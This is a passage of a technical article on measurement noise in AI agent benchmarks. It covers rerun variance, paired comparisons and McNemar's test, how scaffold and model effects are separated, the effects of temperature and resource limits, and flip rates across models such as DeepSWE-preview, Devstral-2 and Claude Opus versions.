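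An attempt at a random task scores either 1 or 0, with a 34.4% chance of a 1, so its total variance is 0.344 × 0.656 = 0.226. Dividing by 500 gives the variance of a single run's score, which is 4.51 squared points, or a standard error of 2.1 points. Rerun noise accounts for 1.5² = 2.25 of the 4.51, and the choice of tasks accounts for the remaining 2.26, though the nearly even split is a coincidence.

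With n runs, the standard error is √(2.26 + 2.25/n).

| Runs | Standard error for these 500 tasks only | Standard error for similar tasks in general |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.5 |

The standard error in the right-hand column can't fall below 1.5 points, however many times the evaluator repeats the test. Attempting 1,000 different tasks once each would bring it down to 1.5 with only as many attempts as two runs of the test.

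The left-hand column is the right one when only the benchmark's own tasks matter. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving test whose questions are public. Most benchmark scores are meant to indicate performance on other tasks as well, and Wang criticizes the developers of Terminal-Bench for publishing confidence intervals that include only rerun noise.

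Even the right-hand column may be too optimistic, because it treats the tasks as independent draws from a larger population. Tasks from the same software project may be hard for the same reasons, and 500 such tasks would contain less information than 500 unrelated ones. More attempts also can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks, as Milletarì and Kundu point out.

The figure of 1.5 is uncertain, because a standard deviation calculated from ten scores is typically off by about a sixth to a quarter. Task-by-task results give a much better estimate. The evaluator calculates the variance of the repeated outcomes on each task, averages these variances, and divides by the number of tasks. In Wang's simulation of five runs on 100 tasks, each with a 50% chance of success, the variance estimate from the five overall scores was about 500 times as variable as the task-by-task estimate.

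### Comparing two agents task by task

In a paired comparison, both configurations attempt the same tasks, and the evaluator analyzes the difference on each task. This rules out the possibility that one configuration scored higher because its tasks were easier, just as giving two students the same exam rules out easier questions as the reason one scored higher.

For two configurations A and B, the variance of the difference is:

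var(A − B) = var(A) + var(B) − 2 cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive when A and B tend to succeed on the same tasks, which makes the estimate of their difference more precise. An unpaired analysis leaves the covariance out. In the equation, subtracting the log-odds of two models on the same task in the same scaffold cancels b, T, S and TS.

Suppose two configurations both resemble DeepSWE-preview in the example above. With one run each, an unpaired analysis gives their difference a standard error of 2.1 × √2 = 3.0 points. If their true success rates rise and fall together perfectly from task to task, pairing removes all the error from the choice of tasks and leaves only rerun noise, 1.5 × √2 = 2.1 points. This matches Wang's rule of thumb, which held on many benchmarks, that the standard error of a paired difference with one run each is about the same as that of a single score. With pairing,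 a lead of less than about 4 points would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Pairing does not reduce rerun noise, so it works best with repeated runs. Wang calculates the gap needed for significance between two models that each solve about half of HumanEval, the set of 164 short Python problems that Chen and colleagues introduced. The gap is about 11 points for an unpaired comparison, 8 for a paired one, and 2 to 4 for a paired one with rerun noise averaged away. The size of the benefit of averaging determines how many runs to plan for.

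McNemar's test is the simplest paired test for success-or-failure results. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) traces the test to McNemar (1947) and its use in benchmark comparisons to Dietterich (1998). The test uses only the discordant tasks, those that one configuration solved and the other didn't. If the two configurations are equally good, each discordant task is equally likely to favor either one.

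*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates the test with 20 hypothetical tasks. Both methods solve seven, both fail four, the new method alone solves eight and the old method alone solves one, so the new method solves 15 in total and the old method solves 8. Nine tasks are discordant, meaning that only one method solves them. The probability that nine fair coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 8 to 1 is 2 × (1 + 9)/2⁹, or about 0.04.

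The totals alone would not have been enough to judge the strength of the evidence. They would also have been 15 and 8 if the new method alone had solved 12 tasks, the other method alone had solved five, and both had solved three. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to five arising by chance is 0.14, which is weak evidence of a difference.

Discordant tasks suggest a real difference only when they split unevenly. A large number isn't enough, because they arise even when nothing changes. In one of Liu and Han's task sets, two runs of the same configuration typically disagreed on 13% of tasks. When there are few discordant tasks, real differences are hard to detect. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* reports acceptance rates of 9.5%, 9.5% and 21.4% for three research agents, but no two of them differed significantly under McNemar's test on the 70 prompts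 graded for all three. The agents could still differ in quality.

When each configuration is run several times, the evaluator can't enter every attempt into McNemar's test as if it were a new task. It is better to average each task's outcomes over the runs, take the difference between the configurations, and repeatedly resample whole tasks to see how much the overall difference varies. *Harness or Model?* (2026), which compares scaffolds while keeping the model fixed, uses this task bootstrap alongside McNemar's test on pairs of runs.

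A significant result applies only to the configurations tested. If model A significantly beats model B in scaffold X, the lead still includes both models' MS terms for X, so B may win in scaffold Y.

### Which effects the results can separate

Suppose model A fails the kernS task in scaffold X, although A solves it in scaffold Y and model B solves it in X. Either A and X work badly together on this task, or the attempt was unlucky. Five more attempts would probably show which. Most datasets contain only one attempt at each combination of task, model and scaffold, so the equation has no term for effects specific to one combination. The residual includes any such effect, together with chance.

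The broader fit between a model and a scaffold, MS, is easier to detect because it affects all the tasks, while luck on separate attempts tends to average out. But if the analyst has only one overall score per configuration, they again can't separate interaction from noise. Even with task-by-task results, anything that affects a whole run, such as a slow model service, looks the same as a poor fit unless the evaluator repeats the run. Bulut adds that two leaderboard entries with the same labels may use different scaffold versions or allow different numbers of attempts, and these hidden differences also end up in the estimate of MS.

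*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) shows how weak the evidence from single attempts can be. It tested three models in four scaffolds, with one attempt at each of 15 tau-bench retail tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Claude Haiku 4.5 by one task in three of the scaffolds and by three tasks in the fourth, and GPT-4o's rank changed from scaffold to scaffold. The paper presents the wider gap as an interaction between model and scaffold. But even if Sonnet solved three tasks that Haiku failed, and Haiku solved none that Sonnet failed, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.25. Both the three-task gap and its difference from the one-task gaps could easily be due to chance.

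Another problem arises when two models have no scaffold in common. If A runs only in its developer's scaffold X and B runs only in Y, the difference between their scores is:

(M of A − M of B) + (S of X − S of Y) + the difference between their pairing effects

Adding 1 to A's model effect and subtracting 1 from X's scaffold effect leaves every predicted score unchanged. No number of tasks or reruns can show which pair of effects is right.

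A third model, C, can link A and B if it runs in both scaffolds. The analyst can compare A with C in X, compare C with B in Y, and add the two differences. Hardy and colleagues prove that if there are no interactions, a chain of shared models and scaffolds is enough to compare any two models it connects. With interactions, comparing A and B through C is less accurate than running them in the same scaffold, because the result includes the pairing effects of four configurations instead of two.

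Software will produce an answer even without such links, because the assumption that the effects come from normal distributions substitutes for the missing data. On the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, Bulut found that 93 of 111 models appeared in only one scaffold. For most entries, the split of credit between model and scaffold therefore depends more on the assumption than on the data. Bulut also analyzed a "connected core" of only 35 of the 166 entries, in which every model has at least two scaffolds and every scaffold at least two models.

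The method works well when enough pairings of model and scaffold have results and the pairing effects are small. Bulut simulated leaderboards with 15 models and six scaffolds, where only 30% or 60% of the pairings had results. When the pairing effects had a standard deviation of 0.3, the estimated model effects correlated at 0.97 with the true ones. With a standard deviation of 1, the correlation fell to between 0.82 and 0.84. Including more pairings helped, but adding tasks made little difference.

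On real leaderboards, developers choose which scaffold to submit with which model and often tune one to the other, which the simulations don't capture. The estimates describe those pairings and may not predict how a model would perform with a scaffold built for another model.

### Picking the best and worst results

Reports often summarize the effect of scaffolds by the gap between the best and worst scores. This gap grows with the number of scaffolds even if they are all equally good, because an unusually high or low score becomes more likely. The table shows the expected gap when scores differ only by normally distributed noise, and its size when rerun noise is 1.5 points.

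| Equally good scaffolds | Expected gap in standard deviations | Expected gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.69 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 2.53 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 3.08 | 4.6 |

On average, the best of ten equally good scaffolds will score 1.54 standard deviations above their mean, or 2.3 points here. A developer who tries ten scaffolds with its own model and one with a competitor's therefore gains an average of 2.3 points by luck. Rerunning the winning scaffold would remove this advantage, because the new score is as likely to be below average as above it.

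Noise also exaggerates real differences. Suppose six scaffolds have true scores with a standard deviation of 2 points. The expected gap between the highest and lowest true scores is 5.1 points, but rerun noise of 1.5 points raises the standard deviation of the measured scores to √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5 and their expected gap to 6.3. The variance component for scaffolds is a better summary than the gap because it excludes the noise and doesn't grow with the number of scaffolds.

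Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, a study of agents that improve their own instructions. They generated 100 alternative sets of instructions and used each one in 16 attempts at each of ten Terminal-Bench tasks. With a two-hour time limit, a randomly chosen set had a success rate of 49.2%. Picking the best of the 100 for each task raised the estimated rate to 61.8%. If all 100 sets were equally good, they calculated, the same procedure would give a rate only a little over 3 points below 61.8%. Roughly nine of the 12.6 points gained therefore came from picking the highest of many noisy results.

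The same noise makes it hard to tell from a table of results which method is best. Zeng and colleagues compared four methods of improving an agent's instructions and calculated how often a table with one run per method would rank the best method first. On Terminal-Bench, it would do so 33% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess. Part of the difficulty is that each run of such a method produces different instructions. There is less variation when comparing two finished sets of instructions.

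### Three definitions of model skill

In the invented example, model A's lead over B ranges from −6 to 14 points, depending on which scaffolds the models run in. Even perfect measurements would not settle which comparison describes the models' relative skill.

Hardy and colleagues define skill as a model's average performance over scaffolds, which is the M term in the equation. This definition suits general claims, such as the claim that one generation of models is better than the last, because they should hold whichever scaffold people use. Measuring skill this way requires results from many scaffolds, and someone has to decide which to include. An outdated scaffold that nobody would choose today can lower the average of a model that works badly in it.

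Model skill can also be defined as the model's score in one standard scaffold, such as mini-SWE-agent for SWE-bench Verified or Terminus 2 for Terminal-Bench, which requires testing each model in only one configuration. This works well for tracking new models over time, since the tester can keep the scaffold fixed. The score also reflects how well each model fits that scaffold, so the single-scaffold ceiling limits its reliability as a measure of average skill. How much this matters depends on the benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Bulut found a correlation of 0.95 between 25 models' results in Terminus 2 and their estimated effects in other scaffolds.

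Skill can also mean a model's score in the best scaffold anyone has found. This definition suits a company that will tune a scaffold to whichever model it buys. It also suits an assessment of whether a model could do something dangerous, since one scaffold that makes it possible is enough. In elicitation, evaluators search for the prompts, tools and budgets that bring out a model's abilities, and the result depends on how hard they search. The best score they find can be too low, because a better scaffold may exist that nobody has tried. It can also be too high, because the highest of many noisy scores probably benefited from chance. A model whose developer spent months on elicitation will also have an advantage over an equally capable model that an outside tester tried for an afternoon.

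## Experiments that repeat an unchanged setup

Repeating an unchanged configuration measures chance directly. Bjarnason and colleagues tested 12 configurations, built from three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings. They ran each one ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

Qwen3-32B is a medium-sized general model, DeepSWE-preview is the same model after further training on coding, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model from Mistral. The researchers wrote one scaffold, nano-agent, themselves, so none of the models can have been trained with it. The other scaffold, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE-preview's developers used it to train their model. Each model ran at the temperature its developers recommend and again at 0. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved and the standard deviation between runs.

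| Model | Temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 23.9 ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4 ± 1.2 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 34.9 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0 | 63.8 ± 1.6 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The gap between the best and worst of ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points across configurations. Ordinary noise would produce about the same gaps, since the expected gap for ten runs is 3.08 standard deviations, or 2.2 to 5.5 points for the values in the table. The gap between only two runs is usually smaller, averaging 1.7 points at the median standard deviation of 1.5 points.

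Results on individual tasks are much less stable than the total. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym at temperature 1.0 had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%, so five attempts would give mixed results on 37% of the tasks. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent at temperature 0.2, the share is 27%. The total changes little because gains and losses mostly cancel. In *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate graphical interfaces, GPT-5 mini scored 52.5% in each of two runs on 278 tasks, yet 17.3% of the outcomes changed, which means that about 24 tasks went from pass to fail and about 24 from fail to pass.

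### How identical attempts drift apart

Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of attempts token by token and found that they typically diverged within the first 1% of the text. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent at temperature 1.0, the median first difference was at token 5.

One example is a task from Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django's Paginator class splits a long list into pages, and the task is to let programmers loop over those pages by adding an `__iter__` method. Two attempts by Qwen3-32B in nano-agent, both at temperature 0, began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, the first continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the second "Let me check the Django source code". The first attempt then searched a single file whose path the model had assumed. It was the right file, but the attempt inserted the new method in the wrong place, which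 broke the Python syntax, and it failed. The second attempt searched the whole directory, examined the code more widely, found the right place and passed.

The two phrases mean almost the same thing, but they led to different commands and so to different prompts from then on. This shows how a small difference can grow. It doesn't show that early divergence decides the outcome, because attempts that end the same way also diverge early. Setting the temperature to 0 delayed the median first difference in nano-agent from token 5 to token 56 for DeepSWE-preview and from token 9 to token 32 for Qwen3-32B, but didn't reduce the variation in either model's scores. The timing of the first difference therefore seems to matter less than whether the agent can plausibly either solve or fail the task.

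### Why temperature 0 leaves variation

At temperature 0, the remaining variation has to come from the tokens' scores or from the environment. Part of it comes from rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, if a computer that keeps only three digits adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 after each addition and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101.

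Hydari and Iqbal point out that rounding alone can't explain the variation, because a computer that adds the same numbers in the same order makes the same errors every time. But the number of requests the server processes together (the batch size) changes, and according to *LLM-42* (2026), the routines that run on the graphics chips split up long sums differently depending on that number.

Mixture-of-experts models can have a further source of variation. They send each token to a few of their many sub-networks, and each sub-network can handle only a limited number of tokens at once. *DiFR* (2025) notes that the sub-networks chosen for a token can therefore depend on the other requests the server is processing, which the user can't control and usually can't see.

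Engineers at Thinking Machines Lab tested the batching explanation by writing routines that give the same result whatever the batch size. With these routines, 1,000 repetitions of the same request produced identical output. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the first version caused a slowdown of about 61.5%.

Fully deterministic software would make a score repeatable without making it more representative. An agent that failed the Paginator task would then fail it on every rerun, even if a trivially different prompt would have led it to the successful search. The standard deviation between runs would be zero even though the score still depended on luck.

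Lowering the temperature also changes the configuration under test. Going from 1.0 to 0 reduced DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in nano-agent and 15 in R2E-Gym, while Devstral-2's scores barely changed. A tester who sets the temperature to 0 to reduce noise may measure a much weaker agent and still get noisy results.

### Memory limits and time limits

In February 2026, Anthropic reported results for Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six machine-resource settings, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks throughout. The strictest setting killed any container that exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, and the most generous had no resource limit.

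| Ceiling | Attempts lost to infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended resources | 5.8% | |
| Three times as much | 2.1% | No significant change (p = 0.40) |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Raising resources to as much as three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes, and most of the attempts that had been crashing would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, the score rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6, so the added resources were helping the agent solve tasks. One task is to fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some AI models first install a large set of data-science packages, which exhausts a tight memory limit before they write any code for the task. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library and stay within the limit.

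The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. Anthropic made ten attempts at each of 227 problems, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory.

Repeating a run averages out chance, such as whether a memory spike happens to hit the memory ceiling. The ceiling itself is part of the setup, so a tight one lowers the expected score in every run. If Anthropic had rerun the strictest setting ten times, it would have gotten a precise estimate of a score about 6 points below the one without a ceiling.

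If two laboratories don't publish their limits, the difference between their setups acts as an extra random error for anyone comparing their scores, and neither laboratory could detect it by rerunning its own tests. Anthropic advises skepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the setups are documented and matched. Slow responses from a busy model service are harder to classify. A company with dedicated hardware can treat speed as a setting, but an outside tester can only spread runs across different times and days, as Anthropic suggests.

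Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, removed the memory and time limits from an 89-task version of Terminal-Bench and ran each model five times in one scaffold. They put the typical gain at 5 to 10 points, but Claude Sonnet 4 gained only 0.7 points and GPT-5.2 gained 11.9. With the limits, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 65.4% and GPT-5.2 scored 62.7%. Without them, GPT-5.2 led by 74.6% to 72.4%. Both gaps are small enough to be noise, but the uneven gains suggest that resource limits don't lower every model's score equally and so can affect a ranking.

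Most of the improvement came from a few tasks that repeatedly timed out, and Gupta and colleagues name five of them. On an 89-task benchmark, always passing five tasks that used to fail every time adds 5.6 percentage points to the score.

### Where the noise is concentrated

In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) tested coding assistants on 16 scenarios, each with a neutral and a rude simulated user, for a total of 32 cases. They chose the model GLM-5.1 because it was capable but erratic enough to reveal variation, and ran it five times in the same scaffold.

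| Passes in five runs | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 |

Sixteen of the 32 cases had mixed results. Podivilov and colleagues still consider the benchmark stable because its overall quality index averaged 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.9. The index is the average of five scores from a language model that reviews the attempt and a sixth score, the pass rate on objective checks such as tests. The pass rate accounted for 60.5% of the variance in the index.

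The pass rate alone is much noisier than the index. In the table, two runs chosen at random disagree on 26% of the cases on average, which implies a standard deviation of about 6 points for a single run's pass rate. The index averages the pass rate with five steadier scores, which hides most of that variation. If two systems were compared on pass rates from single runs, the lead would have to be well over 10 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

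Other benchmarks have fewer unstable tasks. In *ContractBench* (2026), 86.6% of model-task pairs gave identical results across repeated runs, usually three. Eight timing-dependent tasks produced most of the variation, and the other 25 had almost none. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests models on particle physics software, reports that 82.5% of pairs either passed all five runs or failed all five. The average score had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, while the number of passes varied by 0.94 tasks out of 28, or 3.4 points. As in AgentLens, the partial-credit score varied less than the pass rate.

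Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, proposed summarizing this pattern with the intraclass correlation, a statistic that medical researchers use to judge whether repeated measurements agree:

intraclass correlation = variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + variance within tasks)

The variance between tasks reflects differences in their success rates, and the variance within tasks reflects differences between attempts at the same task. A value of 1 means each task gives the same result on every attempt. A value near 0 means all tasks have about the same chance of success, so luck determines which ones the agent solves. The value is about 0.5 for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym at temperature 1.0, where rerun noise and the choice of tasks contributed almost equally to the uncertainty.

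Mustahsan and colleagues made 64 attempts at each GAIA question and at each of 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining information from several documents. GAIA has three levels, from easy to hard. Both models in the table could search the web. They don't report the flip rate, but it can be calculated from their figures as twice the variance within tasks.

| Questions | Model | Solved | Intraclass correlation | Flip rate |
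|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA Level 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.56 | 16% |
| | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.77 | 11% |
| GAIA Level 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.66 | 12% |
| | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.75 | 13% |
| GAIA Level 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 9% |
| | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 19% |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.74 | 13% |
| | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.50 | 18% |

The paper concludes that GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-4o on Level 3 and also more consistent, since its intraclass correlation was twice as high. But GPT-5's flip rate, which is how often outcomes changed between attempts, was also about twice GPT-4o's. The intraclass correlation measures how well one attempt distinguishes an agent's easy tasks from its hard ones. GPT-4o's was low because it failed nearly every Level 3 question nearly every time, so its success rates hardly differed between questions and even a little noise was large by comparison. The flip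 rate is a better guide to whether an agent will get the same result on another attempt.

Their method also inflates the figure when there are few attempts, because it estimates the variance between tasks from each task's average result without subtracting the noise left in those averages. For GPT-4o on Level 1, the figure fell from 0.65 with two attempts per question to 0.56 with 64. This bias alone would produce about 0.64 with two attempts, so it accounts for nearly all of the fall.

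### Whether better models are steadier

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran each of 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times per task on GAIA and on 26 tau-bench tasks without known grading errors. They define outcome consistency for a task with success rate p as (2p − 1)² and average it over tasks. A task's value is 1 if every attempt has the same result and 0 if exactly half succeed.

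Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. A broader reliability score, which also covers how well models handle reworded instructions, among other things, rose only slightly over the two years. The rise was moderate on tau-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest this may be because larger models have more ways to approach a problem.

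Another possible reason is that the measure gives its highest score to a model that fails a task every time. A small model that can't do the hard tasks will look consistent on them, and a better model that solves each of them half the time will score close to zero. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to 0 where they could, but reasoning models don't offer that setting and ran at their providers' defaults, so some of the newer models may have had more randomness in their sampling than the older ones.

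Gupta and colleagues tested more recent models and report pass@1 and pass@2 for most of them. Because pass^2 equals 2 × pass@1 − pass@2, the flip rate is twice the difference between pass@2 and pass@1. Halving the flip rate, dividing by the number of tasks and taking the square root gives the standard deviation of a single run's score. The table shows the results of these calculations for SWE-bench Verified and for Deep-SWE, a set of 113 coding tasks that need larger repairs.

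| Benchmark | Model | pass@1 | Flip rate | Standard deviation of one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-OSS-120B | 64.6% | 15% | 1.2 points |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.8% | 6% | 0.8 |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 96.6% | 1% | 0.4 |
| Deep-SWE | Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.3% | 29% | 3.6 |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 72.6% | 18% | 2.9 |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.3% | 13% | 2.4 |
| | Kimi K3 | 77.0% | 19% | 2.9 |
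| | GPT-6 Astra | 77.7% | 8% | 1.9 |

The figure for GPT-OSS-120B is close to the 16% that Magnuson and colleagues found in a different scaffold, which gives some reassurance about the method. On SWE-bench Verified, the best models now solve nearly every task nearly every time, so their scores vary little between runs. The 1.5 points of noise that Bjarnason and colleagues measured with weaker models is about four times the noise in Claude Opus 5's score. On Deep-SWE, Claude Opus 5's outcomes flip between runs on 18% of tasks and there are only 113 tasks to average over, so a single run has about twice the noise that Bjarnason and colleagues measured.

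Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra have almost the same average score on Deep-SWE, but Kimi K3's outcomes flip between repeated runs more than twice as often. A configuration's average score therefore doesn't fully determine how consistent it is.

Published margins of error can mislead even with five runs per model. Gupta and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra's Deep-SWE score as 77.7%, plus or minus 3.4 points. That margin is calculated as if five attempts at each of 113 tasks were attempts at 565 different tasks. It should be about 1.7 points if only these 113 tasks matter, and about 7 points if the score is meant to represent similar tasks in general.

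### Longer tasks

There is less evidence on long tasks because each attempt is expensive. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) used Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks that grades each attempt as a pass, a partial success or a failure. They ran eight models five times each on the same 50 tasks in one scaffold. The share of tasks whose grade changed at least once ranged from 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 38%.

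They also analyzed five leaderboard runs for each of five configurations on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks. Between 27% and 42% of tasks passed in some runs and failed in others. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 43 tasks in its first run, but failed 21 of those in at least one of its other four runs.

These percentages grow with the number of runs, so they are not flip rates. If an agent solves a task 90% of the time, its result flips between two runs 18% of the time, but five runs give mixed results 41% of the time. Newer versions didn't always vary less. GPT-6.1 Sol varied less than GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench, but on Agents' Last Exam, Opus 5.5 varied on 38% of tasks, compared with 22% for Opus 5.

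Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to be noisier because early differences have more steps to grow. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of ten models with over 23,000 attempts, partly supports this. For its four strongest models, the variance in success rates was at least 2.37 times as high on long tasks as on short ones. For the weaker models, the variance was lower on long tasks because they failed so consistently. The ratio also reflects differences in task difficulty, so it doesn't measure chance alone.

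Changes in success rate could explain both groups' results more simply. An attempt that succeeds with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50%. Longer tasks are harder, so they move a strong model from near-certain success toward 50%, which raises the variance, and a weak model from about 50% toward certain failure, which lowers it. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), GPT-5 models solved 93%, 41%, 26% and 7% of tasks as the tasks grew longer, and the standard deviations over three runs were 6, 17, 23 and 6 points. Standard deviations from three runs are very rough, but steadily compounding differences would have made the longest tasks the noisiest. Length may still add noise of its own, and separating the two effects would require comparing long and short tasks with the same success rate.

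### What reruns miss

Sediqin and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two campaigns with the same configuration. In one, 22 of 87 tasks had mixed grades over five runs. In the other, which used 50 of those tasks, 23 had mixed grades. A random selection of 50 should have contained about 13. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, so an unrecorded condition probably changed between the campaigns.

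How a model is served can also affect scores more than rerun noise does. Podivilov and colleagues hosted GLM-5.1 themselves for their five runs and tested it once through OpenRouter, a service that resells access to models. The OpenRouter run had a quality index of 60.6, about seven standard deviations below the self-hosted average. Five more runs on either service alone would have made that service's score more precise but would not have shown the difference.

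Rerunning an unchanged setup also can't show how much the scaffold affects the score, because the scaffold stays fixed in every rerun. Devstral-2 at temperature 0.2 scored 63.5% in nano-agent, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Ten runs in either scaffold alone would have made the model look precisely measured without revealing the 29-point gap between the two.

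## Experiments that keep the model and replace the scaffold

Devstral-2's 29-point gap is far too large to be rerun noise, but it comes from one model in two research scaffolds. Liu and Han tested how much the choice of scaffold matters among those programmers use at work. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and reran many of these configurations unchanged to measure how much results vary between runs. Switching scaffolds has a detectable effect only if it changes the results more than rerunning the same configuration does.

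They divided the usable tasks of SWE-bench Verified into two sets. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks, which annotators had judged would take a programmer more than an hour. Four of the models also attempted the remaining 447, of which 445 produced usable scores. The agents had no internet access. In earlier attempts with access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models had looked up the published fix 71% of the time.

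### The rerun as a yardstick

On the 45 hard tasks, replacing the scaffold changed about as many outcomes as a rerun did, and replacing the model changed twice as many. The similarity score in the table compares the files edited in two attempts at the same task, and equals 1 when the two sets of files are identical.

| What differs between the two runs | Median flip rate | Similarity of edited files |
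|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a rerun) | 13% | 0.80 |
| The scaffold | 13% | 0.79 |
| The model | 26% | 0.74 |

Flip rates detect some effects much better than others. Suppose an agent solves a task with probability p in one scaffold and q in another. Two attempts, one in each scaffold, give different results with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two attempts in the same scaffold differ with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q), which average p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting this average gives:

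extra flips caused by the swap = (p − q)²

If a new scaffold raised the success rate on every task by 10 points, the total score would rise by 10 points but the flip rate would rise by only 1 point (0.1²). The matching flip rates therefore make it unlikely that one scaffold nearly always solves many tasks that another nearly always fails, but they are only weak evidence against a modest gain spread over many tasks.

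Liu and Han also checked whether each scaffold reliably won particular tasks. For two Qwen models, they took the tasks on which a pair of scaffolds disagreed in each of two runs. The same scaffold won both times on five of these tasks, and the winner changed on seven, which is about what chance would produce.

Pass rates on the 445 easier tasks are a better test of small average differences. Where the table shows two figures, they come from two runs.

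| Scaffold | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 69.7% | 78.2% | 82.7%, 84.0% | 95.1% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 71.5%, 70.3% | 79.3% | 82.7%, 80.9% | 93.1% |
| OpenCode | 66.6% | 70.1% | 82.9%, 84.3% | 93.4% |

Averaged over the four models, Claude Code scores only 0.2 points higher than mini-SWE-agent, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2, although its system prompt and tool descriptions are about 20 times as long. The estimate for a single model is less precise, because one run on 445 tasks reliably detects only differences of about 5 points or more. On the 45 hard tasks, scores averaged over seven models differed by at most 1.5 points between any two scaffolds.

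The two DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash runs show how a single run can mislead researchers about a scaffold effect. In the first run, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, which was significant even after correcting for the three pairwise comparisons (p = 0.024). Over both runs, the lead was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

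Liu and Han found little sign that models perform best with their developer's own scaffold. On the hard tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. On the larger set, it scored 2 points higher with Claude Code, but the difference was not significant after correction. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 of the hard tasks with DeepSeek's own command-line scaffold and between 19 and 23 with the three general scaffolds.

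The results were similar outside software repair, although Liu and Han tested this mainly with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, two runs per scaffold ruled out differences of more than 2 points. On 150 data-analysis questions, Claude Code had the highest score in the first run and the lowest in the second.

### Effects that reverse with the model

OpenCode differed more from the other two scaffolds. With Qwen3.8-27B, it scored 8 and 9 points below them on the 445 tasks, well beyond what chance would explain.

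Much of the deficit seems to come from a limit on the length of a single model reply. Qwen3.8-27B sometimes reasoned for so long that it reached this limit. Claude Code then prompted the model to continue. OpenCode didn't, and 34 of its attempts ended there, nearly all without any edits to the code. Only one of the 34 passed. When Liu and Han left out every task on which either scaffold's attempt had hit a limit or crashed, OpenCode's deficits fell to 3.4 and 4.6 points, about half their original size.

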